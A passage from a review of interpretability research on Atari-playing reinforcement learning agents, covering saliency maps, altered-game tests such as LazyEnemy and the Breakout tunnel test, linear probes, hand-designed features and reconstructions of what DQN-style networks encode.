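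Many Atari games have a mostly black background, so covering an object with black resembles removing it, while covering it with grey adds a new shape. The results suggest that a saliency map shows how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of change, and that a different kind can produce a different map. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for studying the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for studying the value of the state, with a perturbation that suits the application.

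The test is imperfect because a half-restored screen is unlike anything the agent saw in training. Some agents gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the original. A poor result could therefore come from the agent behaving strangely on unfamiliar images rather than from a bad ranking.

### Agreement and ground truth, 2025 and 2026

Beylier and colleagues compared agents more coarsely, by adding up the relevance on each object across a fixed set of 50 screens. They trained ten agents with each of four learning methods on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, bricks received about 60% of the relevance for DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO, which both learn policies directly. Gradients and a blur-type method also showed that the DQN agents relied more on bricks.

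Bricks cover a large area and have strong edges, which could inflate their share on any map. The comparison between learning methods partly avoids this problem because all the agents processed the same kind of screen through the same network design. The difference also showed in how the agents played, since recolouring the bricks ruined the DQN agents' scores but hardly affected those of A2C and PPO.

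These results weaken the case for applying Greydanus and colleagues' findings to DQN. A2C is closely related to A3C, yet A2C agents relied on different things than DQN agents did, even at similar scores. The differences between learning methods were statistically significant in all four games. DQN agents may therefore not share an A3C agent's lack of response to the ball in Pong or its sudden response to the left wall in Breakout.

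Agreement between methods still does not prove that a map is correct, because the methods may share a bias. Researchers have full access to a DQN's weights, but they have no independent way to check which objects its outputs depend on. Maier and colleagues propose testing explanation methods first on the Atari console itself, because people already understand how it works. They built two versions of the console that let gradients pass from the screen back to the memory, the game program and the joystick. Both versions exactly reproduced the screens and memory contents of 64 games.

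On such a system, a researcher could use a saliency method to find which byte of memory determines a pixel's colour, then check the answer. Maier and colleagues demonstrated the idea with gradients from the screen to the joystick. Their paper does not compare saliency methods on trained agents, and a method that works on the console's program could still fail on a neural network.

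## Changing the game to test the explanations, 2017 to 2026

Claims about an agent's strategy refer to features of the game, such as where the tunnel is, how close an enemy is or where the ball is heading, whereas saliency maps only highlight pixels. Researchers can test such a claim by changing one of these features and letting the agent play on. Explanations that fit ordinary play equally well can predict different results after the change. The proposed Breakout test, for example, would move the gap in the wall to see whether the agent's shots follow it or keep going to the same place.

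An intervention can mislead if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls this a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, sliding the wall to the left moves the tunnel but also changes the tunnel's distance from the ball, so either change could explain a difference in the agent's behaviour.

Precise changes to Atari games are difficult because the emulator provides only the picture and 128 bytes of unlabelled memory. Some researchers rewrote the games so they could edit them freely. Others worked out which byte held an object's position and overwrote it during play. Most tested agents other than DQN, so their results provide only limited evidence about DQN.

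### One brick short of a tunnel

John Foley, Emma Tosch and colleagues proposed the tunnel test in *ToyBox* and carried it out. They trained two Breakout agents with PPO2, an implementation of PPO. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points in the normal game. The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 of the 864 points available, so it usually got well into the second wall.

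The researchers tested every brick in the wall as the last one left in a tunnel, with 30 trials for each. The agent failed if it lost the ball or did not hit that brick within four minutes of game time.

The median time to hit the target ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. If a step is one decision, that is about 1 to 27 seconds. An agent that could exploit any tunnel should have been quick wherever the gap was. Instead, the agents sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The agent with less training favoured the right side, and the other favoured the centre column. Foley and colleagues concluded that their agents were "only good at making one specific tunnel".

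A lack of incentive to aim is unlikely to explain this, because by the earlier estimate for DQN, a breakthrough one shot away adds more than four bricks to the discounted return. The measure is imperfect, though, because a brick at the top of a narrow shaft is harder to reach than one at the bottom, even for a player with perfect aim. Comparing the time taken to hit each brick with the time for the same brick in a full wall would show whether the agent aimed at the open shaft at all.

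Two further tests help to explain how the agents could score so well. In one, the researchers left a single brick on the board. The time the agents took to hit it again varied widely from brick to brick, with no obvious pattern, so they were not good at aiming at a last brick either. In the other, the researchers launched the ball at different angles, including some that the agents may never have met in training. Both agents coped well. The agent with more training cleared the wall at least once in 30 trials from every angle except horizontal, where the ball never reaches the paddle or the bricks, so it had probably not memorised a sequence of moves. The agents could return the ball in a fairly wide range of situations but had little control over where it went.

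DQN might do better than PPO2 on the tunnel test. Beylier and colleagues found that DQN agents depended on the bricks much more than PPO agents did, so a DQN agent's shots might follow the layout of the wall more closely. But the left-hand tunnel that the Technion researchers saw could be another fixed preference, and the PPO2 results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Raised paddles and bricks that cost points

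Kansky, Silver and colleagues at Vicarious ran the Breakout experiments that Marcus later cited against DQN, and reported them in *Schema Networks* (2017). They wanted to show the advantages of their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules between objects and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. For comparison, they trained A3C agents, some on the image alone and some with extra input channels that labelled the objects.

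The agents learned on ordinary versions of Breakout and then played altered ones without further training. The table shows average scores per episode, with standard deviations in brackets. Scores can be negative because agents lose points when they drop a ball.

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 (20.1) | 11.1 (17.4) | 41.4 (6.3) |
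| Solid wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 (17.4) | 8.0 (14.6) | 35.2 (12.2) |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere after each hit | 6.8 (5.0) | 6.9 (6.2) | 21.4 (5.0) |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 (14.6) | −17.5 (17.4) | −0.1 (0.3) |

Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle or how the paddle controls the ball. But they published no score for A3C in ordinary Breakout, so the table does not show how much raising the paddle lowered its score. The agents had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number DeepMind used for DQN in 2015, and may already have been weak at the ordinary game. The Schema Network scored 36.3 in the ordinary game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score.

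A further experiment is more informative because it tests the specific claim that the agent knows which bricks bring rewards. Kansky and colleagues trained both systems on walls where six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one. The losing bricks made up a third of the wall, at random positions. This time both systems trained until they stopped improving. In the test, all the winning bricks were on one half of the wall and all the losing bricks on the other.

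An agent that hit both halves equally often would average zero. The A3C agents averaged −3.8 from the image alone and 1.6 with labels, and the Schema Network averaged 5.8. A3C showed no clear preference for the winning half, although scores varied between episodes with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

These agents had learned to collect points from mixed walls without learning to aim for the bricks that gave points. A DQN agent has the same kind of incentive and might have the same difficulty, or a worse one, because two colours of equal brightness look identical in its greyscale input. The experiments support Marcus's claim that an agent can play one version of Breakout without the skills to play another, but they do not show how DQN would respond to a raised paddle, because none of them included DQN.

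### How researchers had used saliency maps

Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen applied the same approach to saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, all of which treated the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention. Forty also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did.

Some of the explanations were unfalsifiable. For example, *Graying the black box* claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues objected that it is unclear what observation would count against "misunderstanding". They recommended that explanations state which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

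Two of the three claims with further experimental evidence were about i-DQN, the modified DQN from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Maps had suggested that the agent memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so the researchers added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent passed the pellet and kept making its usual moves. In Space Invaders, it usually shot from the far left, which helped clear a triangular formation of invaders. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the invaders.

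Both results are consistent with the agent having learned a routine. They are among the few direct tests of strategy on a relative of DQN, but each is a single demonstration, and i-DQN's learned reference points may encourage memorising.

Images that raised a Seaquest agent's Q-values often showed low oxygen, even for actions other than "up", so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned when to surface. For the third test, they watched the agent play several games and found that it died mainly from running out of oxygen.

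### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues ran three case studies, using ToyBox to edit the games. Their agents learned with A2C and had the same convolutional design as DQN. For every altered state, the researchers made a gradient map, a blur map and an object map.

The first case study examined the tunnel in Breakout. The saliency map was bright around a partly dug tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and steer the ball towards them. To test this, the researchers moved the bricks sideways and measured the average saliency in a box around the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the bricks and stayed about as bright.

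It became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. In another version, they reflected the whole scene, so that every object kept its position relative to the others. Neither change restored the original pattern.

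Breakout plays the same way when mirrored, so an agent with a general understanding of tunnels would have no reason to treat the two sides differently. This agent's network did treat them differently, so the original tunnel's brightness on the map depended partly on the tunnel's position on the screen, which the map itself did not show.

The experiment did not measure where the agent aimed. A network can respond unequally to two tunnels and still guide the ball into both, because training does not require symmetrical responses. The ToyBox experiment measured where the ball went, but it used PPO2 agents. Together, the two experiments cast doubt on whether agents of this kind have a general tunnelling skill, although they tested different agents.

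### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent tends to reach a given score at the same point on the same route. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent used the score to help decide where to go next.

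To test this, they changed only the displayed score during play, in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it at every step.

They ran 50 samples of each of the four changes and tracked the reward and the saliency of the score display over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the reward, usually because the agent died early. The saliency maps in *Graying the black box* had needed this kind of test. The result shows that the digits affected this agent's choices and not just its predicted value. A score display that starts at 3,000 might have disrupted the network simply because normal games don't start that way, but a fixed score below 200 should be familiar from early play.

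The saliency of the score display followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered games, even when the agent played much worse. From the maps alone, someone could have guessed that the score mattered, but not which changes would harm the agent's play most. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour.

They supported this by comparing, at each step, how far the reward and the saliency departed from those in an unaltered game. For object maps, the correlations were 0.27, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.12. The researchers describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The larger problem for the maps is that the correlations are weak, since even 0.27 accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The p-values also probably overstate the evidence, because successive steps in a game are not independent.

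### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient on the saliency maps when they came close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. If the explanation is correct, saliency and distance should be negatively correlated.

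For object maps, the correlations in ordinary play were mixed, with −0.28 for one enemy and 0.12 for another. The paper also lists −0.298 for an enemy with a p-value of 0.35, but over 1,000 frames that p-value fits a correlation of −0.03, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was close to zero.

The blur maps gave a clearer pattern.

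| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The researchers write that they found no correlation with the blur method either. Their table contradicts this for ordinary play, where all five correlations are negative and highly significant. So the people who thought nearby enemies lit up were partly right about what they saw. But for four of the five enemies, the relationship disappeared or reversed when the researchers changed only the distance. Something else that varied with distance in ordinary play, such as the player's place in the maze, may have produced the original correlations.

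The intervention used only enemies that were already salient, which narrows the range of saliency and could hide a real effect. It also measured saliency rather than whether the agent escaped, and an agent could reliably avoid nearby enemies even if they didn't appear brighter on a saliency map.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can argue that the maps are meant to suggest hypotheses, and that a false lead is not a failure if someone then tests it. Atrey and colleagues accept this use, and recommend treating maps as an exploratory tool and combining them with experiments or other methods. In their Amidar study, for example, the map highlighted the score display, which led them to discover that changing the score harmed the agent's play.

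The reply does not justify most of the published claims, because the researchers who made them did not test what the maps suggested. It also depends on the maps suggesting the right hypothesis. In Pong, maps suggested a sensible way of playing, and researchers found the real problem by another method.

### Following the opponent in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read. Their system, SCoBots, receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

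This works because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, with a small delay. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of Pong, measured positions in every tenth frame and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

With a correlation of 0.996, the typical error in estimating the ball's height from the opponent's is √(1 − 0.996²), or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere on the court, which is about 156 pixels tall, that standard deviation would be 45 pixels and the typical error about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so by this rough estimate, copying the opponent would put it in front of the ball most of the time.

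Training does little to make a Pong agent follow the ball if following the opponent's paddle works nearly as well. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may even be more reliable, because the ball flickers on the screen. This may not apply to DeepMind's DQN, which merges consecutive frames to deal with flickering.

To test whether ordinary neural networks had learned the same shortcut, the researchers made two modified versions of Pong. In one, the opponent played normally but was invisible. In the other, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stood still after returning the ball until the agent hit it back.

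Suppose the ball is coming towards the agent near the bottom of the court, and the agent's paddle is in the middle. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is also near the bottom, so an agent that follows either the ball or the opponent will move down. In LazyEnemy, the opponent may still be at the top, where it last hit the ball. An agent that follows the ball will move down, but one that follows the opponent will move up and lose the point.

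The neural networks had the same design and input as DeepMind's DQN, but learned with PPO. They averaged 16.4 out of a possible 21 in ordinary Pong. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show that the networks used all three sensibly. With the opponent hidden, they fell to the level of random play. The SCoBots agents fell just as far.

Delfosse and colleagues report similar drops for DQN agents, whose maps also highlighted all three objects. One agent completely outplayed the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden. This is the most direct evidence that DQN itself can learn the shortcut, but the paper gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how consistent the effect was.

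The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects available to SCoBots. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible, so the game does not require watching the opponent. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also produced an agent that did not depend on watching the opponent.

### Scores against a lazy opponent

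The invisible version removes an object that was always present in training, and a network might react badly to that alone. LazyEnemy is a fairer test because the ball and both paddles stay visible. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for it. The researchers create the change by overwriting the console's memory as it runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and they had to find the one the game uses, because the game immediately restores the other if it is changed.

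| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained on LazyEnemy | not given | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not given | −20.1 |

Agents trained on ordinary Pong went from winning easily to losing heavily when tested on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1, so the version is not too hard for this learning method or its input. The people, who had practised only the ordinary game, did about equally well in both, though they were poor players and there may have been as few as three of them.

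The shortcut does not explain everything the agents did. An agent scoring −12.6 wins about eight points to the opponent's 21, whereas random play wins about one. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents facing such changes as incapable of catching the ball, which overstates this result. The agents may have combined information from the ball and the opponent, then made mistakes when the two conflicted. Hiding only the ball would help show how much they used it.

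The finding also does not settle how Greydanus and colleagues' A3C agent played Pong. As the ball approached, the agent's blur maps showed little response to anything but its own paddle, so they do not suggest that it was tracking the opponent. Running the agent in LazyEnemy would test this directly.

*HackAtari* also tests whether agents memorise routes, as the Technion researchers' Pacman agent may have done. PPO agents trained on the first maze of Ms. Pac-Man scored 2,312 there but 456 in a different maze. Agents trained in the second maze scored 2,228 there, and people did slightly better in it than in the first. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agents followed a remembered pattern and had not learned to navigate. The drop fits that explanation, but the agents might also have failed to recognise the new corridors. Moving the pellets or ghosts within the familiar maze would distinguish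 between these explanations.

### DQN on simplified games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the tests to more learning methods, including DQN and two of its variants, C51 and i-DQN. C51 predicts a distribution of returns, and i-DQN is unrelated to the agent of the same name in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, and the emulator randomly repeated their previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising an exact sequence of moves.

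The researchers chose changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard, because an agent that fails at a harder game may fail simply because of the added difficulty. If people keep their scores on the altered game and the agent does not, the failure more likely comes from how the agent plays. The researchers had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents did.

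Averaged across 17 games, all the learning methods, including PPO and the two variants of DQN, scored significantly lower on the altered versions. IMPALA, which used a larger and more complex network, still averaged above human level after the changes. Blüml and colleagues inferred that an agent's design affects its ability to adapt more than its learning method does.

They attribute the drops to shortcuts in general, but a drop alone does not show which shortcut an agent used, or whether it used one. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. An agent that fails there might have relied on the cars' movement, or its network might produce poor outputs for an unfamiliar screen. LazyEnemy supports a more specific conclusion because the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut, and the change separated the ball from the paddle that normally follows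 it.

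## What the hidden layers encode, 2015 to 2026

An agent that fails in an altered game may not have detected the objects on the screen, or it may have detected them and still chosen the wrong action. Researchers can try to tell which happened by reading game variables from the network's activations. They have also tested how well an agent can play with untrained features, turned internal states back into images, and compared activations with human brain activity.

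### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read one game variable from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether DQN represents the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. She records the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for thousands of screens, together with the true position, which she gets from the console's memory. She then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier, which gives every possible position *k* a score

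score(*k*) = *u*ₖ · *h* + *c*ₖ

and picks the position with the highest score. Here *h* is the list of activations, and *u*ₖ and *c*ₖ are numbers that the probe learns. Finally, she tests it on new screens. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful one could do much of the work of finding the ball itself.

As with the Space Invaders map, a high probe score means little without comparison scores from raw pixels and an untrained network. A linear probe could find the ball from raw pixels alone, since a ball below the wall brightens one part of an otherwise black area. Training has made the ball's position easier to read only if the probe scores higher on the trained network than on both the raw pixels and the untrained network.

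Other variables make a harder test. No linear probe on raw pixels can detect whether any column of the Breakout wall is completely open. Take four boards that are identical except for two columns of bricks:

- A: the left column is missing
- B: the right column is missing
- C: the lower half of both columns is missing
- D: the upper half of both columns is missing.

Only boards A and B have an open column. Each brick is missing from exactly one of A and B, and from exactly one of C and D. Any weighted sum of pixels therefore gives A and B the same combined score as C and D, so no threshold on that sum can separate the two pairs. If a linear probe could separate such boards using DQN's hidden layer, but not using an untrained network's, that would be good evidence that training had produced a general feature for gaps.

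### Probing 22 games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a set of probing tests for 22 games. They used annotated copies of the original game programs to work out what the bytes in the console's memory meant, and labelled 308 variables. Breakout has 35, including the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates, the score and the presence of blocks in the wall.

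The study's main aim was to compare ways of training a network without rewards. Each network used a version of the 2013 DQN's convolutional design, took one full-size grey frame and produced 256 features. Each probe was trained on 35,000 frames and tested on 10,000 others, with no duplicates between the two sets. The study excluded variables that hardly changed.

The probe had to choose among the 256 possible values of a memory byte. Anand and colleagues measured its success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its predictions of a value that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds). If precision is 60% and recall is 50%, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55.

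The table shows the results for screens from random play. "Small objects" covers the positions of balls and missiles in all the games.

| Network | Average of 22 games | Small objects | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Trained to compress and redraw the frame | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
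| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trained to pick out the features of a later frame | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Anand and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The paper's own method trains the network to recognise which frame comes next, for each small patch of the picture as well as for the whole. This helps the network encode small objects such as balls and missiles. A network trained only to redraw the frame is penalised very little for leaving out a ball, because the ball covers so few pixels.

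The untrained network averaged 0.44, more than half of what the same design scored when trained on the labels. The untrained network cannot play any of the games, yet a probe can read many variables from it. A successful probe therefore does not show that an agent uses the information, or even that training put it there.

Easy clues can also keep a network from encoding other information. In Boxing, a network can match frames in time almost perfectly using the on-screen clock. The network trained to pick out later frames had an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the player's two coordinates.

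### Agents that play well and probe badly

Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO, the policy-learning method used in several of the tests on altered games. For these probes, all the screens came from a PPO agent's play.

| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | Trained PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
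| Space Invaders | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The trained agents did worse than the untrained network in 20 games, the same in Asteroids and better only in Tennis. Networks with the same convolutional layers averaged 0.78 on such screens when trained on the labels, so the network's design does not explain why the trained agents did worse.

The PPO agent that supplied the Pong screens scored the maximum of 21. An agent with that score must respond to the ball, or to something that moves with it, such as the opponent's paddle. The test may miss this because it counts only exact values as correct, so a probe that places the ball one pixel too high gets no credit. To play, an agent only needs to know whether to move up or down. Training for reward can make the features less exact by giving similar activations to screens that require the same move. Measuring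 the probe's average error in pixels would show whether the agents had kept a rough position.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not probe a DQN agent. In their relevance comparison, Beylier and colleagues found that DQN depended far more on the bricks in Breakout than PPO did, so DQN may retain different information. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a skilled agent's last layers must contain a list of objects and their coordinates.

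### From readable information to used information

For DQN's last hidden layer, a researcher can check from the weights alone whether a direction found by a probe affects the agent's choice. The output layer is linear, so the difference between the Q-values of two actions is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a′*) = (*w*ₐ − *w*ₐ′) · *h* + (*b*ₐ − *b*ₐ′)

Suppose a probe finds that the ball's height varies along some direction *v* in the 512-dimensional final hidden layer. Adding ε*v* to the activations changes the difference between the Q-values of actions *a* and *a*′ by ε(*w*ₐ − *w*ₐ′) · *v*, where *w*ₐ is the vector of output weights for action *a*. If this change is zero for every pair of actions, moving along *v* never changes which action DQN picks.

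Breakout has four actions, so only three independent combinations of the 512 activations affect the agent's choice. On average, a random direction has 3/512 of its squared length, or 0.6%, within those three dimensions. The activations can therefore carry a lot of information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the choice.

Even if the result for *v* were zero, the ball's height could still affect the choice, because other directions may contain the same information. For earlier layers, the researcher would also have to edit the activations and run the rest of the network. The most convincing result would be that the agent moves left after an edit makes the activations look as if the ball were on the left.

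Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find candidate directions without choosing the variables in advance. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to an agent that plays a game of sorting shapes into buckets. This agent is neither an Atari player nor a DQN, but the procedure could be adapted:

1. Save the agent's internal activations *h* at many decisions.
2. Train an encoder to turn each *h* into a code *z* with no negative numbers and few large ones, and a decoder to rebuild *h* from *z*.
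3. Train a further linear layer to predict the agent's action scores from *z*, so that the code keeps information that matters for behaviour.
4. Check which entries of *z* are active when a human-defined concept applies, such as a particular shape or bucket.

In DQN, the third step would predict Q-values instead of action scores. That step would also complicate the interpretation, because training the code to predict the agent's actions makes its entries more likely to correspond to actions. One could switch off an entry, rebuild the activations and watch the agent play to test whether the network itself depends on that feature.

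*Rastermap* presents a method for sorting recordings of many neurons so that those with similar activity lie next to each other. It applies the method to units from all layers of trained DQN agents during single playthroughs of Pong, Space Invaders, Enduro and Seaquest. In Pong, the units formed sequences that repeated with each volley, and different parts of the sequence corresponded to the ball moving right and left. The sequences in Space Invaders and Seaquest were less orderly.

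A network's activity should repeat when the picture on the screen repeats, and an untrained network would probably show some of this repetition too. The result for Enduro is more informative. Most units were active in only one kind of scenery, such as night, fog or ice, but a small set, mostly in the higher layers, was active in more than one. These units may respond to features of the driving that do not depend on the scenery. A researcher could test this by placing the same cars at the same distances in daylight and in fog and comparing the units' activity.

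### Playing with features that nobody trained

DQN's output layer only computes weighted sums of 512 learned features. Liang, Machado and colleagues asked in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) how well an agent could play if people designed the features and the program learned only the weights. They tried to copy three advantages of DQN's design: it can respond to objects' relative positions anywhere on the screen, it receives several frames, and its small filters suit small objects.

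The first version of the feature set divided the screen into 224 tiles and recorded which of the Atari's 128 colours appeared in each. The next added a feature for every pair of colours and every offset between tiles, to capture relative position. One such feature might record that yellow appears three tiles below red, anywhere on the screen. To capture motion, a third version added similar features that compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier. The last version replaced single pixels with "blobs", which are connected regions of one colour. It had about 115 million possible features, though very few were present on any one screen.

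The program learned the weights with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value. It therefore avoids the maximum that inflates DQN's predictions. Liang and colleagues trained 24 agents per game for 200 million frames each, the same number as DeepMind's DQN. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Relative positions | With motion | With motion and blobs | DQN |
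|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,403 | 5,544 | 4,626 | 2,311 |
| Frostbite | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 |
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 | 401 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |

Of the 24 blob agents, the middle-ranked one beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and the best did so in 32. The middle-ranked agent reached 75% of the human tester's score in 20 games and the best in 34, compared with 29 for DQN. Liang and colleagues judged their agent competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. They suggested that the general form of DQN's features may matter more than the specific features it learns for each game.

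The comparison favours DQN in one respect and Liang and colleagues' agents in another. DeepMind reported one training run per game and chose the best version of the network from that run, whereas Liang and colleagues averaged the scores of the final versions. However, their agents saw colours, while DQN's input was greyscale.

This result helps explain how an agent can score well while understanding little about a game. An agent can play Pong almost perfectly by adding up fixed features that record which colours are near which others. In Frostbite, the blob agent closed 78% of the gap between random play and the human tester, compared with 6% for DQN. Lake and colleagues had contrasted DQN, which scored poorly at Frostbite, with human learners who have a model of the game, but an agent evidently doesn't need such a model to score much better than DQN did.

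In Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, however, the learned features had a large advantage. The best of the 24 Breakout agents that used blob features averaged only 190 points. Liang and colleagues suggested that DQN does well in games that require a view of the whole screen, which features for pairs of objects cannot easily provide. The blobs also describe the Breakout wall poorly, because a full row of bricks merges into one blob, and removing the brick at one end shifts the blob's recorded position by only half a brick. DQN's tunnelling may therefore depend on features that these agents lacked, though the comparison does not show which ones.

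### Reference points turned back into pictures

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, by Annasamy and Sycara, introduced i-DQN, a network designed to be easier to interpret. It stores 20 reference points, called keys, for each action. Each key is a list of 256 numbers, like the network's internal representation of a screen, and is paired with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network compares the current screen's representation with each of an action's keys, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the keys' values as that action's Q-value. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on keys with values of −10, 5 and 25 give a Q-value of 17.5.

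A second part of the network learns to rebuild the screen from its representation. Annasamy and Sycara fed the keys into this part to see what each one stood for. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for keys with a value of 25 showed yellow smears in many places, arranged differently for each action. The researchers suggested that the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man where a particular move was good.

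The smears could also be blends, since each key has to stand for many screens at once. The rebuilding part never received a key during training, so the pictures it makes from keys may be unreliable.

Annasamy and Sycara tested whether the agent worked by matching memorised arrangements. They chose actions from the pictures alone, according to how closely the current screen resembled the picture for each key. If the agent relied on memorised arrangements, these actions should usually have matched its own. They matched 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions. With small grey pictures, agreement fell to 20%. They wrote that 80% to 90% would have suggested memorisation, so by their own standard the pictures are weak evidence for it. The tests with the added pellet and the upside-down formation of invaders are much stronger evidence.

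Their results also show a conflict between reconstructing the screen accurately and playing well. Giving reconstruction ten or a hundred times more weight improved the pictures but lowered the Ms. Pac-Man score by around 45%. This fits the low probe scores of the PPO agents, since details that help to reconstruct a screen may be of little use for predicting reward.

### Generating the screens an agent values

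Researchers who study image classifiers often use activation maximisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one of the network's outputs. This can produce a picture of what the output responds to. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) reports that the method produced images that looked nothing like the game when applied to a DQN agent. Blurring and other standard ways of keeping the images realistic did not help.

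They concluded that the network's features were too simple to reconstruct a game screen. That would agree with Annasamy and Sycara's description of shallow features. But DQN trains only on game screens, so its training does not prevent it from giving a high Q-value to a meaningless pattern.

Rupprecht and colleagues therefore restricted the search to images that resembled the game. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play and trained a generator to compress each frame to a short code and redraw it. An ordinary generator often omits the ball in Pong, so they gave more weight to pixels that affected the agent's output. They also trained the generator so that the agent's outputs would be the same for the redrawn frames as for the originals. They could then search the codes for a screen with a chosen property, such as a high Q-value for "left", a low value for even the best action, or a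 large gap between the best and worst actions.

To check the pictures, they let agents play while seeing only the redrawn frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with the original frames, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. In Q\*bert, the agent's score fell from 64 to 31, so the generator had lost something the agent needed.

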